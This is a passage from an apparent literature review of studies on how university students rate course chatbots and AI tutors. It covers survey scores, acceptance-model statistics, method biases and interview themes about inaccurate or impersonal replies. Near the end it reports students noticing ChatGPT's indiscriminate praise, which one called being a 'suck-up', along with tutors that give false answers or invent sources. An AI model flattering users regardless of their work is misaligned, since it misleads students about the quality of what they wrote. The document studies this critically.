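Students sometimes rate a chatbot they have little experience with. In the April 2025 undergraduate thesis *Chatbots in the Classroom*, Hunt studied the chatbot in HelpMe, an online help centre for an upper-year computer science course at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus. The chatbot retrieved information from course materials and answers the instructor had provided.

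Most of the 83 survey participants were open to using chatbots for academic help, especially if the university supplied them. Many gave neutral answers about this chatbot's capabilities, but they may have used it too little to form a firm opinion. According to the system's logs, most students used it only once or twice, and use fell sharply after the first weeks of term. Students' openness to course chatbots in general is therefore weak evidence that they accepted this one.

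The survey covered attitudes to AI in education, willingness to use chatbots, the choice between course tools and outside ones, and usefulness compared with email and office hours. Hunt does not list wrong answers or emotional distance among the topics, so their absence from the results does not indicate how common they were.

Cimen and Bolatli (2026), in *The effect of using a chatbot integrated with the ARCS motivation model*, tested an even shorter period of use but asked students directly about problems. After a two-hour lecture on respiratory physiology, 25 first-year nursing students at Yalova University in Türkiye spent one hour with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini is a general-purpose chatbot, but the students uploaded their lecture notes and told it to review them together.

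Students' average rating of the chatbot's usefulness, across 14 items on a five-point scale, rose from 3.68 before the lecture to 3.92 after the hour of study. Ease of use stayed just below the midpoint, at 2.94 before and 2.96 after. In written answers, 22 students said the chatbot sped up their learning, 12 said it could give incorrect or incomplete information, and at least 9 must have said both.

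Complaints about accuracy were much more common here than at Trinity, where 4 of 36 students criticised the answers. A likely reason is that Cimen and Bolatli explicitly asked about difficulties and limitations. Some of the 12 may also have been repeating a general warning about AI, since the students described what the chatbot could get wrong in some cases, and Cimen and Bolatli did not check its answers.

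When asked about contact with the instructor, twelve students said the chatbot complemented the instructor, while two said it reduced their academic interaction with him or her. None of the four open questions covered whether the chatbot itself felt impersonal.

### Rating the chatbot against a teacher

*Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* reports three rounds of using the chatbot ChatGMP at the Technical University of Denmark. In a master's course on good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making products such as medicines, students interview a fictional company to find out whether it follows the rules. Teachers used to play the company, and ChatGMP takes their place, so students could compare the two. The chatbot searches a database for the past question most similar to the student's, retrieves the answer a teacher once gave, and has a language model write a reply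 from it.

ChatGMP's developers chose a small model, FLAN-T5 base, because it stays close to the stored answer and so is less likely to make things up. This made its answers more accurate but less adequate. Students complained that answers were repeated, or were correct but had nothing to do with the question. The chatbot also did not remember the whole conversation, so students had to explain the context again in each follow-up.

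In spring 2025, 43 of the 113 students chose to interview ChatGMP, and 18 of them (42%) answered the survey. Their ratings averaged 4.17 out of 5 for happiness with the experience, 3.67 for the quality of the answers and 4.22 for willingness to recommend it. The ratings of the 13 respondents who had interviewed a teacher averaged 4.69, 4.00 and 4.92 on the same questions. Only the difference in willingness to recommend was statistically significant.

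These students chose whom to interview. When those who used the chatbot explained their choice, ten answers mentioned curiosity, six mentioned lower stress and three mentioned a wish to help develop the tool. People with such motives are likely to judge the chatbot leniently.

In the autumn 2025 crossover study, six students interviewed both a teacher and ChatGMP, for about 45 minutes each. The teacher scored higher than the chatbot for happiness (4.50 against 3.17), answer quality (4.33 against 2.33) and recommendation (4.50 against 2.50). (The paper's text gives 4.50 and 3.17, the figures quoted earlier, as ratings of answer quality, but its results table shows that they are the happiness scores.) Four students preferred the teacher and two liked both.

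The drop in approval may not be due to students seeing the alternative, because the participants had changed too. These six worked half-time in companies and had taken part in real audits, whereas the spring students were new to the subject. The group was also so small that one student moving from 1 to 5 would raise the average by 0.67.

The complaint about emotional distance was unusually specific. One student in the crossover missed "the feeling of real audit", and a spring student wrote, "i think you lack the human part." Real auditors have to interview people, so a mechanical interviewee makes the exercise less realistic as well as less pleasant. But some spring students chose the chatbot because they would have felt awkward questioning a professor.

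### Scores and complaints side by side

| Chatbot | Approval score | Main accuracy or adequacy complaint | Main emotional complaint | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity assistant | 4.19 of 5 for helpful answers | Vague or incorrect answers (4 students) | None recorded; nobody asked | 36 of 43 (84%) |
| MoodleBot | 4.4 of 5 for helpful answers | The comparison covers ratings only | The comparison covers ratings only | 30 of 46 volunteers (65%) |
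| Walter | 85% satisfied | False or incomplete details of cases | Wish for better human support; no direct question after the trial | Up to 38 students; enrolment not given |
| HelpMe | Most open to chatbots, many neutral about this one | Not a listed survey topic | Not a listed survey topic | 83 students |
| Gemini in physiology | 3.92 of 5 for usefulness | Incorrect or incomplete information (12 students) | Less interaction with the instructor (2 students); no question about coldness | Chatbot group of 25 |
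| ChatGMP, spring 2025 | 4.17 of 5 for happiness | Repeated or unrelated answers | Lack of "the human part" | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| ChatGMP, crossover | 3.17 of 5 for happiness | Generic answers, misunderstood questions | No feeling of a real audit | 6 of 6 |

The approval scores cannot be ranked against one another because they variously measure satisfaction, usefulness and happiness. The emotional column contains little, mainly because none of the rating items described here covered whether students felt that the chatbot cared about them. Complaints about this could appear only if students volunteered them.

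The accuracy complaints are also dated, because GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and FLAN-T5 base are far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Complaints about adequacy may last longer, since even a stronger model can't quote a case that isn't in the database.

### Whether enthusiasm lasts

Bognar and Khine (2025), in *Balancing enthusiasm and engagement*, surveyed students at two Hungarian universities in the first week of a semester and again near its end. Surveying twice can show whether students' opinions changed during a course, which a single survey at the end can't. The first survey had 724 valid responses and the second had 642. Twelve teachers had redesigned their courses around general-purpose chatbots, and every student took a preparatory course in using them. About three-quarters of the students mainly used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.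 This suggests that the semester fell in 2023 or 2024.

Bognar and Khine conclude that students were enthusiastic at first and became less so. Their main evidence is that openness to new technologies fell from 4.54 to 3.74 out of 5, with similar falls on three related items. But the wording of these items changed between the surveys. At the start, students rated the statement "I am open to trying new technologies or methods in my learning." At the end, they rated whether, when using AI chat, "I feel like the world opens up to me when learning." A student who was as keen on chatbots as before could still rate the second statement lower because it seemed exaggerated.

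Most of the items that kept their wording moved the other way:

- Usefulness for understanding concepts rose from 3.29 to 3.86.
- Usefulness for preparing assignments rose from 3.14 to 3.49.
- Usefulness for exam preparation rose from 2.89 to 3.22.
- Frequency of use rose from 2.75 to 3.30, where 3 means "sometimes" and 4 "often".

Trust also rose, from 2.96 to 3.13 among students aged 24 or under and from 2.42 to 2.95 among those over 40, but it still ended near the midpoint of the scale, well below the rating for understanding concepts. Students seem to have kept their enthusiasm for chatbots as study tools and come to find them more useful, while still trusting them only moderately.

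Bognar and Khine did not match individual students' answers across the two surveys, so some of the change may reflect who was still answering at the end. The teachers had also built chatbots into classwork and homework, so more frequent use does not necessarily mean more enthusiasm.

Voluntary use tends to come in bursts. At Trinity, students asked few questions at first and the most around exams and deadlines. O'Regan, Basu and Kokaram (2026) saw the same pattern when they ran assistants in two courses, with 23 and 21 students, for about 12 weeks in 2026. O'Regan and Kokaram also cite OwlMentor, a chatbot that 16 master's students used to work with scientific literature. Recorded activity fell from 150 events to 71 in mid-course and recovered to 121 before the exams, while the students' ratings of its usefulness declined during the course. Low use in an ordinary week is therefore a poor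 guide to whether students will want the chatbot before an exam. The decline in HelpMe's use after the first weeks is a worse sign, because most of its users tried it only once or twice.

### How the survey method affects the scores

Seven of Trinity's 43 students did not respond. If all seven had given the lowest possible rating for helpfulness, the average would have been 3.67 instead of 4.19, and if all had given the highest, it would have been 4.32. The result is favourable either way. For ChatGMP in spring 2025, 25 of the 43 users did not respond, and the same calculation for answer quality gives a range from 2.1 to 4.4. Those extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule out that the typical user was dissatisfied.

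Trinity's response rate was probably high because students earned 1% of their grade for taking the survey. Such a reward brings in indifferent students, who tend to skip surveys that offer no reward, but it may also bring in some who click through without much thought.

A very small group gives an imprecise average even if everyone responds. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025) tested a programming tutor on six teachers and seven learners, who used it for 30 to 45 minutes. The learners rated the statement "I find the AI tutor useful" 3.43 out of 5 on average, but their ratings varied so much that the true average for similar learners could plausibly be from about 2.0 to 4.8. The learners were also 23.7 years old on average, while the tutor was meant for pupils aged 14 to 16.

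That study also shows a risk of designers evaluating their own tool. In a short table of selected results, Happe and colleagues list teachers' ratings of 4.5 for usefulness as an addition to teaching materials and 4.6 for ease of use. The learners' rating of 3.43 appears only in the full results, alongside their comments that the answers were too generic or too cautious. Happe and colleagues don't hide these results, but a reader who looks only at the table gets a more favorable picture.

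The designers also write the survey questions. O'Regan and Kokaram acknowledge that statements such as "enhanced my overall experience" probably inflated agreement, because people tend to agree with statements they read. Politeness can also raise scores, and may have done so for KNUSTbot. Students in the physiology study answered the same 28 items twice in one session of about three hours, so they could easily guess which way the researchers hoped the scores would move.

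Finally, a high score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Cimen and Bolatli randomly assigned 75 students to three groups, and the chatbot group improved most on a test taken straight after studying. But only that group filled in the acceptance questionnaire, so the random assignment does not help to explain the rise in the group's usefulness ratings.

A course chatbot is often best compared with the general-purpose chatbot that students already have. In informal tests, O'Regan and Kokaram often found ChatGPT's answers as good as those of their own assistant. Their assistant was better on private course information, such as the date of a quiz, and on technical details too recent for ChatGPT. Their survey did not ask students to compare the two, so the 4.22 for "beneficial" shows that students valued having an assistant, but not how much of that benefit they would have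 got from ChatGPT anyway.

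## Why students can rate a chatbot highly and still complain about it

Acceptance questionnaires rarely cover whether a tool's answers were correct. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2026) used 24 statements, such as "An AI chatbot would be of use to me while I am learning" and "I plan to use an AI chatbot while learning in the future". None of the 24 mentions wrong answers, so a student who had noticed several mistakes in a chatbot's answers could still strongly agree with both statements.

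### The Technology Acceptance Model

Most such questionnaires go back to the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people take up a new technology. It works in steps:

1. People judge how much the tool would improve their performance (perceived usefulness) and how little effort it would take (perceived ease of use).
2. Ease of use adds to perceived usefulness, since a tool that is hard to operate helps less.
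3. The two beliefs together shape the intention to use the tool.
4. The intention leads to actual use.

Pyae (2026), in *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education*, traces the later versions. A revision in 2000 added output quality, or how well people think the tool does its job, as one source of perceived usefulness. In 2003 a unified model merged eight competing theories and included social influence, or whether people who matter to you think you should use the tool. Its 2012 extension added enjoyment, price and habit. Chatbot researchers often add trust, because a chatbot's answer may be false and a student may be unable to check it.

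Pitts and Motamedi found a path coefficient of 0.385 from usefulness to intention. This means that if two students gave the same answers about ease, trust, enjoyment and social influence, but differed by one standard deviation in how useful they find chatbots, the model predicts that their intentions would differ by 0.385 of a standard deviation. That is about 0.4 points on this five-point scale, where one standard deviation is roughly one point. The coefficient describes differences between students, and it does not show that making a chatbot more useful would raise anyone's intention by that amount.

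Two factors can also be linked indirectly, through a third. If trust is linked to usefulness (0.428) and usefulness to intention (0.385), the indirect link between trust and intention is the product of those two values, about 0.165.

### Three studies from 2026

Pitts and Motamedi analysed answers from 229 undergraduates at a large American public university. The students watched a short introductory video and then rated AI chatbots in general, not a particular one. The paper doesn't give the date of the survey. The five factors together explained 70% of the variation in intention to use a chatbot:

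| Factor | Direct link to intention | Indirect link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.385 | None in the model | 0.385 |
| Enjoyment | 0.247 | 0.163 | 0.410 |
| Ease of use | 0.142 (could be chance) | 0.116 | 0.258 |
| Trust | 0.077 (could be chance) | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Social influence | 0.093 (could be chance) | 0.483 | 0.576 |

Social influence has the largest total effect partly because of how the model is set up. Pitts and Motamedi assumed that other people's opinions affect trust and enjoyment, so the total for social influence includes its indirect effects through both. The survey can't confirm that the effects run in this direction.

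Lan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, surveyed 538 students in the Chinese province of Fujian in November and December 2025. They asked about conversational AI in general and used a different model, in which a chatbot's qualities produce feelings and the feelings lead to use. Attachment, meaning an emotional bond with the chatbot, had a coefficient of 0.460 with students' reported use, compared with 0.314 for trust. Human-likeness was most closely tied to attachment (0.507), followed by warmth (0.322) and responsiveness (0.132). For trust the order was different, with responsiveness first at 0.280, then warmth at 0.217 and human-likeness at 0.194. (The results table prints warmth's total link to use as 0.096. Its component paths add up to 0.246, which also fits the confidence interval beside it, so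 0.096 is evidently a misprint.)

This result does not show that attachment matters more than usefulness, because the model left usefulness out. It also does not show that students were very attached to their chatbots. The coefficient could be just as high if most students felt almost no attachment and the few who felt a little used chatbots more. The result is therefore compatible with many students finding chatbots mechanical.

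The largest of the three studies, which also has the oldest data, is *Positive Affect and Academic Skill Development Through ChatGPT in Higher Education* (Thango, Matshaka and colleagues, 2026). It used answers from 12,035 ChatGPT users in 135 countries, given between October 2023 and February 2024. Positive feelings while using ChatGPT, such as curiosity and excitement, were associated with a favourable attitude towards it (coefficient 0.267) and with students' own sense that their academic skills had improved (0.199). A favourable attitude was also associated with that sense of improvement (0.354), which is not the same as measured learning.

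On the whole, students thought well of ChatGPT but were not excited by it. Their attitude towards it, which covered whether it was useful and effective, averaged 3.58 out of 5, while their positive feelings averaged 3.02, almost exactly the midpoint.

The paper's exact coefficients may be unreliable. Positive feeling is the model's only predictor of attitude, and a single predictor with a coefficient of 0.267 can explain only about 7% of the variation, but the paper reports 36.7%. The age table also lists only 15% of respondents as aged 18 to 24, although 82% were undergraduates.

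### What trust adds

Trust had a similar correlation with intention in the American sample (0.72) and with reported use in the Chinese one (0.68). Its direct coefficient, however, was close to zero in the American model and 0.314 in the Chinese one. The likely reason is that Pitts and Motamedi included usefulness in their model, while Lan and colleagues had no usefulness score. Students who trusted chatbots also found them useful, so usefulness accounted for most of the link between trust and intention. Thango and colleagues did not include trust in their model.

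Students can approve of a chatbot and still care whether its answers are right. The American trust items asked whether students could "depend on" or "count on" a chatbot for assistance, which is very close to asking whether it is useful, and Pitts and Motamedi acknowledge that the two scales overlap. Even so, students gave trust a lower average score (3.40) than usefulness (3.68) or intention to use chatbots (3.80). Enjoyment averaged 3.32. Many students evidently plan to use chatbots that they trust only moderately.

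### How one student can do both

An overall rating covers a whole term of use, while a complaint may concern a few answers or one kind of task. The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a tutor on GPT-4o for a cybersecurity course at an American university and surveyed 293 of its students at the end of spring 2025. Of these, 163 agreed that the tutor helped them understand concepts, but only 119 agreed that they could trust its information, so at least 44 found it helpful without agreeing that they could trust it.

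When Tompkins and colleagues asked students where the tutor was most and least useful, 119 comments praised it for giving them a direction to start in and 50 criticised it on the same task. For debugging, 49 comments were favourable and 54 unfavourable. Students who asked more focused questions trusted the tutor somewhat less (a rank correlation of −0.23), but their ratings of its usefulness did not differ reliably from other students'. Perhaps they noticed more errors and could work around them. Some researchers avoid relying on an overall rating by collecting one after each reply, as in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), where the lowest option was "misleading or wrong feedback".

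Students may also be comparing the chatbot with having no help. In the questionnaire for *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), students answered separate questions about accuracy and about whether the assistant improved results "compared to doing it alone". Most questionnaires leave students to choose their own comparison, and the choice matters a lot. In the cybersecurity course, 51.5% of students said the tutor helped them complete challenges. But among those who compared it with human teaching assistants, 58% rated it worse for understanding concepts and 61% rated it worse for clearing up confusion. The advantage they mentioned most often was that it was always available, so even a tutor that is sometimes wrong may be the best help students can get late at night.

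The wording of open questions affects how many complaints appear. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on a GPT-4o tutor for circuit analysis, reports that when students were simply asked whether the tutor's homework feedback was useful, 90.9% of the 66 responses were positive. One response reported errors, and another said that the tutor had marked a correct answer wrong. In the Turkish physiology study, which asked directly about limitations, nearly half of the students mentioned possible errors or gaps. Students who are asked for a drawback will usually think of one, but the chatbots and subjects also differed, so wording can't account for the whole gap.

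Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, raises ratings. It may have affected Pyae's study, which looked at software for building AI automations rather than a study companion. In March and April 2026, 103 engineering students in Thailand rated 12 statements after a two-hour workshop. None of the statements was reverse-worded, and the averages for the six qualities they were meant to measure all fell between 4.00 and 4.28. Output quality averaged 4.16, yet one student commented that the tool was "too inconsistent" and gave inaccurate results. Adding a statement such as "The answers are often wrong" would reveal which respondents agree with everything.

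However, agreement bias is probably not the main explanation. MoodleBot's testers rated its answers highly but on the whole did not prefer it to a real tutor, so they were not agreeing with everything.

### How a class can produce both

The praise and the complaints may also come from different students. Suppose that 40 students rate a chatbot from 1 to 5, and that 10 of them report wrong answers:

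| Students | Rated it 5 | Rated it 4 | Rated it 3 | Rated it 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who report no wrong answers | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4.60 |
| 10 who report wrong answers | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.20 |
| All 40 | 18 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 4.25 |

The class average is 4.25, although a quarter of the class reports wrong answers and six students gave a 3 or lower. Real data can look similar. Pyae's overall mean was 4.10, with 64 students averaging at least 4, 31 between 3 and 4, and 8 below 3, including one at 1.42. People can also favour some uses of AI over others, rather than dividing into fans and sceptics. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) sorted PhD researchers into four groups by attitude, and one group was fairly comfortable using AI to summarise literature but much less comfortable using it to write or analyse data.

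If dissatisfied students stop using the chatbot and don't answer the survey, the average rises further. In the example, losing the two students who gave a 2 would raise it to 4.37 and cut the share reporting wrong answers from 25% to 21%. Researchers also sometimes exclude students who rarely or never use AI. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) surveyed 57 people but analysed only the 44 who used AI at least occasionally for coursework. This can raise approval because heavier users tend to view AI more favourably, as the Swedish survey and *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) both found.

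A survey of users can miss many students, as usage logs show. Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel (2026), in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education*, counted how many students used Syntea, the study assistant of a German distance university, in February 2025, when it ran on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of 76,485 enrolled students, 44,035 used it that month and 42% did not. Schaaff and colleagues think some of the non-users may have disliked it, but they also list other reasons: not every course offered Syntea, and some students were writing a thesis, ill or on holiday.

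The cybersecurity survey is unusual because it reached many students who had stopped using the tutor or cut back. They made up 168 of the 293 respondents, and 77 of them said the tutor was bad at harder challenges. Their inclusion may be one reason only about half of the class rated the tutor helpful, well below the approval in most course surveys. Still, dropout can't explain why the same student both recommends and criticises a chatbot, as at least 13 of KNUSTbot's 34 users did.

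### Causes and outcomes in one questionnaire

The models are also prone to common-method bias. A student typically rates a chatbot's usefulness and their intention to use it in the same few minutes, on the same scale. If the student is in a good mood, likes AI in general or tends to pick high numbers, both scores go up. The two scores then correlate across a class even if finding a chatbot useful has little effect on whether students intend to use it.

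To work out the size of the distortion in a simple case, suppose that a third of the variation in each of two opinion scores comes from the same ticking habit. The scores will have a correlation of 0.33 even if the opinions are unrelated, and 0.53 if the opinions have a correlation of 0.30.

Pyae found that a single factor accounted for 73.1% of the variation in the 12 items, well over the 50% that researchers conventionally treat as a warning that people may be answering out of habit. Some of this may be a real general attitude, since beginners who have used a tool for two hours can hardly separate its usefulness from the quality of its output. The data aren't enough to tell how much is attitude and how much is habit.

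Thango and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could have inflated their coefficients, and that they did not measure causes and outcomes at different times or include an unrelated question to detect it. Lan and colleagues checked how far their measures overlap and concluded that the bias was not a concern, but this check is indirect. Pitts and Motamedi put their items in random order, which reduces the influence of neighbouring questions but not that of a respondent's mood.

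Asking the same people to rate two chatbots removes much of the bias from those who rate everything highly, because they do so for both. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), by Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, compared ratings from 116 students and employees who used both their German university's chatbot and ChatGPT. The respondents trusted the university's chatbot more and noticed fewer hallucinations in it. The comparison doesn't remove bias from a general fondness for the university, though, and Hannig and colleagues suspect that its logo and colours made people less critical.

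### The case for acceptance models

Defenders of these models can reply that bias is unlikely to explain these correlations entirely. Usefulness and intention had a correlation of 0.80 in the American study, and in the simple case above, a ticking habit would have to account for 80% of the variation to produce that on its own. The link also appears in many samples. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found an average correlation of 0.389 between expected performance and intention, and 0.576 between attitude and intention. Pitts and Motamedi cite earlier research in which intentions correlated strongly with later behavior.

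The Technology Acceptance Model was designed to predict whether people will use a technology, which a university needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a chatbot. Its predictions are least reliable when use is voluntary and students have alternatives. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), about half of the instructors who described their experience mentioned uneven or lower than expected use. One found that students ignored helpful tools unless using them earned bonus points or was required by the course. Another said students' own AI tools were already good enough for weekly assignments.

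## What students say in interviews and written comments

In interviews, journals and written comments, students describe what went wrong, which ratings seldom show. A student who gives a chatbot a low rating for trust may have received a false formula, a correct answer to a different question, or only a hint an hour before a deadline.

### How researchers turn transcripts into themes

The usual method is thematic analysis, which looks for recurring patterns in text. Huang and Willems (2025), in *Empowering Educators in the Age of AI*, applied it to the journals, chat logs and final assignments of 14 master's students in Singapore. They followed six steps:

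1. Read all the material several times.
2. Attach short labels, known as codes, to passages that bear on the research question.
3. Group related codes into possible themes.
4. Review the themes so that each is coherent and none overlap.
5. Define and name each theme.
6. Write up the themes, with quotations as evidence.

Researchers use judgement when they group students' comments into themes, and a theme's name can hide what the students said. Annamalai and Nasor (2025), in *Exploring ChatGPT in education*, surveyed 83 undergraduates at a university in the United Arab Emirates between September and December 2023, and interviewed 20 students who actively used ChatGPT for coursework. Their theme of relatedness included codes for a complaint, the lack of emotional engagement and social connection, and for praise, such as ChatGPT's help with writing professional emails or preparing for networking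 events. They had taken their three themes from self-determination theory in advance, and one interview question asked about "challenges related to relatedness", which made some mention of missing human contact very likely.

A theme's frequency, or how often it comes up in the material, can differ widely from its prevalence, the share of students who had the experience. In the cybersecurity course described earlier, Tompkins and colleagues counted 83 mentions of wrong or misleading information in the written answers of 293 students. But they added up mentions over five questions, so one student could account for as many as five. Twenty of the mentions came from the question about why students had stopped using the tutor, which each student answered once. So between 20 and 83 students made the complaint, or 7% to 28%.

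Even that range doesn't measure the share of students who received a wrong answer, because none of the five questions asked about errors. Some students may have noticed an error but written about something else, and others may have received a wrong answer without noticing. When asked directly in the survey, fewer than half agreed that they could trust the tutor's information.

Interviews with 8 or 20 people are even less suited to measuring how common an experience is, particularly when researchers pick active users, but they can show that it occurs and what it is like.

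### Complaints about the answers

Du and Chen (2026), in *Exploring English for academic purposes learners' engagement with ChatGPT-4*, followed eight learners at a private language institute in China from May to September 2025. The learners recorded their screens while they revised essays with ChatGPT-4. Within 48 hours they watched the recordings and explained their decisions to the researchers.

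Mazor, Iobidze and colleagues asked 15 students from several Israeli institutions to summarise an academic article with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, then interviewed each student for about 15 minutes about the emotions involved. Their 2026 conference paper, *Like a Friend Who Knows Everything*, is in Hebrew and does not give dates or chatbot versions.

What students loosely call inaccurate or unhelpful includes at least six different complaints:

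| Complaint | Reported case | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The tutor "confidently gave answers that were just wrong" (Tompkins and colleagues) | Accuracy |
| Invented source | Students found made-up sources or statistics (King's College London poll) | Accuracy |
| Generic or shallow reply | Answers "too vague to actually help me move forward" (Tompkins and colleagues) | Adequacy |
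| Reply that ignores the course | Lecturers give better guidance because students work within the faculty's framework (Mazor and colleagues) | Adequacy |
| Misread question | A student asked for ideas and got a whole essay (Du and Chen) | Adequacy |
| Hint when the student wanted an answer | "give correct commands pleaseee" (Tompkins and colleagues) | Usually a deliberate teaching choice |

False statements can create further problems for students. The cybersecurity student in the table also said that the wrong answers "sent me down the wrong path", and another student had to correct the tutor. But students are sometimes wrong to reject an answer. One of Du and Chen's learners said that ChatGPT's suggestion to replace a dash with a colon made no sense, because the model essays on an official website used dashes. ChatGPT's comment had called the dash correct and offered the colon as a more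 formal alternative, so the disagreement was about style and nothing in the comment was false.

The evidence on invented sources comes from a poll rather than interviews, so it shows that students run into invented material but not what happened next. A student can detect an invented source without knowing the subject by looking up the reference. One of Annamalai and Nasor's interviewees described doing this kind of check, comparing what ChatGPT wrote with trusted sources.

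**Generic or shallow replies.** One Israeli student found ChatGPT's summary mediocre because it was just a list of points, and thought Claude's was more focused. Another said ChatGPT used so many terms she didn't know that it might as well have been speaking Chinese. Either response could still have been correct. Too much detail was also a problem for a student in Singapore, who felt "a little overwhelmed" by feedback that arrived all at once.

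The student who struggled with ChatGPT's vocabulary trusted Claude more and found its use of headings calming. Headings make a summary easier to follow, but not more accurate. The interviews are also a weak basis for ranking the three products. One participant said she had not tried Claude or Copilot because they required her to open an account and approve the use of personal information.

**Replies that don't fit the course.** The Israeli student who preferred lecturers' guidance said the chatbot has information about many tools, but not about which ones the faculty uses. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, several students praised the tutor's fit with the course in written comments, but students' ratings favoured it only slightly over general-purpose chatbots as a help with learning.

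**Misread questions.** The learner who received a whole essay had wanted only ideas and tips from the first of two prompts. The essay's structure seemed "almost perfect", but it did the part of the work that the student had wanted to do. In the cybersecurity course, a student wrote that the tutor "commonly got confused about what I was asking" and kept suggesting the same step. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), an analysis of undergraduates' chat logs, found that students often clarified their request and carried on after a breakdown. A misreading may barely affect an overall rating if the student can fix it with one more message.

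**Hints.** Tompkins and colleagues instructed their tutor to act as a Socratic mentor, guiding students with questions instead of solving problems for them. Some students resisted. One asked six times for the commands that would complete a challenge, and another asked "can you just give me the answer?" after 13 messages about faulty code. Such requests made up only 3.5% of all messages. The tutor mostly followed its instructions. In a sample of 379 conversations, its last reply suggested a direction or broke the problem into steps in 73% and gave a solution in 15%.

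Happe and colleagues likewise explain that the generic, cautious answers their learners complained about were meant to encourage reflection. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) found in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* that human tutors who hold back answers get the same complaint. In their study, one human tutor taught under both a "human" and an "AI" label.

A tutor may also give a vague hint because it cannot solve the problem. The cybersecurity tutor had no access to the solutions, so it may have been unable to give better hints on hard challenges. One student reported that it "just keeps going in the same circle", and another switched to ChatGPT o3, a model built for longer reasoning, because the tutor did not seem to think hard enough. Students cannot tell from an unhelpful reply whether the tutor is withholding the answer or does not have it. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the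 instruction to withhold answers and see whether the tutor can then solve the problem.

As models improve, they should make fewer false statements, but they will still deliberately give hints if their instructions require it.

### Formulaic wording, automatic praise and not being understood

"Impersonal" is just as broad. Students may mean that the wording is mechanical, that the praise is empty, or that they aren't talking to anyone who understands them.

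The complaint about wording is clearest in Huang and Willems's study. The two instructors of a course in qualitative research methods built four custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own written instructions. The tools ran on GPT-4 and helped students refine research questions, practise interviews, analyse field notes and apply a design method. Huang and Willems listed "Emotional Disconnect and Formulaic Responses" as a drawback, and wrote that some students found the output too mechanical and lacking in emotional nuance.

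The one student quoted on this point called the responses "a bit formulaic" and not human enough, and added, "The language could tonally match the personas better." The personas were the invented interviewees that the practice tool played. The student was complaining about unconvincing acting, which makes for poor interview practice, and did not mention feeling uncared for. Students who missed "the human part" in the Danish auditing exercise had a similar reason. The theme's name is therefore broader than the evidence printed under it. The students also kept their journals in a course taught by the tools' designers, which may have softened their criticism.

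The Israeli students disagreed about ChatGPT's praise and caring tone. One was annoyed that it kept telling her she was perfect and wonderful, called it a bit of a suck-up, and preferred Claude because it gave the answer without all the wrapping. Another felt that ChatGPT really cared whether the information had been useful and whether the user was satisfied. Mazor and colleagues note that some students saw the caring style as exaggerated or as detracting from academic seriousness. Praise also gives students no information about their work if they receive it whatever they write.

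One of Annamalai and Nasor's interviewees said that ChatGPT was helpful but "doesn't have the capacity for emotional or social connection". Another said its effect on social connections was neutral because it is basically a tool for ideas and information. A third called it "a virtual friend". In the survey, students agreed more strongly that ChatGPT addresses their questions about learning (an average of 4.13 out of 5) than that it understands their learning preferences (3.59).

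The interviewee who saw ChatGPT as a neutral tool was describing it, not necessarily complaining about it. People can believe that a chatbot is unable to care about them and not mind. Coding every such remark as emotional disconnect will overstate how many students feel let down.

Some complaints that seem emotional are about teaching. Du and Chen conclude that several learners still valued the empathetic, step-by-step support of a teacher. The learner they quote tried an essay topic with ChatGPT and took it to her teacher the next day. She valued the teacher's guidance because it "prepared me for handling similar ones in the future". A chatbot could in principle be instructed to teach that way, even if it seemed no warmer.

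### Relief and freedom from judgement

Many students see it as an advantage that no person is involved. Five of Du and Chen's eight learners described positive emotions such as reassurance or confidence. One said that ChatGPT's feedback "reduces my anxiety" and added, "I no longer feel alone". These are the learners' own impressions, and Du and Chen did not compare these learners with others who received a different kind of feedback. The first author also gave them a one-hour seminar on using ChatGPT beforehand, which may have raised their expectations.

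In the Israeli interviews, students described what they find hard about asking people. One student said he could have the chatbot explain something a thousand times, since its time is unlimited and it won't get annoyed if he doesn't understand. A second felt that asking friends wasted the friends' time. A third was less comfortable asking lecturers, because they have her grade in mind and any question might have consequences. She said the chatbot "owes me nothing", so she could ask it anything.

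A cybersecurity student said they "didn't feel judged asking simple questions" that they would not have wanted to bring to a teaching assistant. In *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*, some students who chose the Danish chatbot over a teacher expected to avoid the awkwardness of interrupting a long answer to ask their next question.

Some students use the chatbot to prepare for talking to people rather than to avoid it. One of Annamalai and Nasor's interviewees, who has social anxiety, used ChatGPT to find topics for conversation at networking events. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same habit among students who use AI to adapt to life in a new country, not only to study. In its survey, students strongly preferred human help, but in interviews they spoke of not wanting to bother people, and one feared "being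 a creep". According to the paper, students weigh the social risk of being judged by a person against the technical risk that the AI is wrong. This would also help explain why students keep using a study companion they only half trust, since getting a wrong answer in private can seem less bad than looking foolish in front of others.

It is unclear how many students feel this way. In the cybersecurity survey, Tompkins and colleagues counted only 8 mentions of lower social barriers, compared with 25 of constant availability, so at most 3% of the students brought up the fear of judgement. Mazor and colleagues heard about it much more, but they had planned to ask about emotions. Students may also be reluctant to admit in a course survey that they are afraid of looking stupid.

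### When one student reports both

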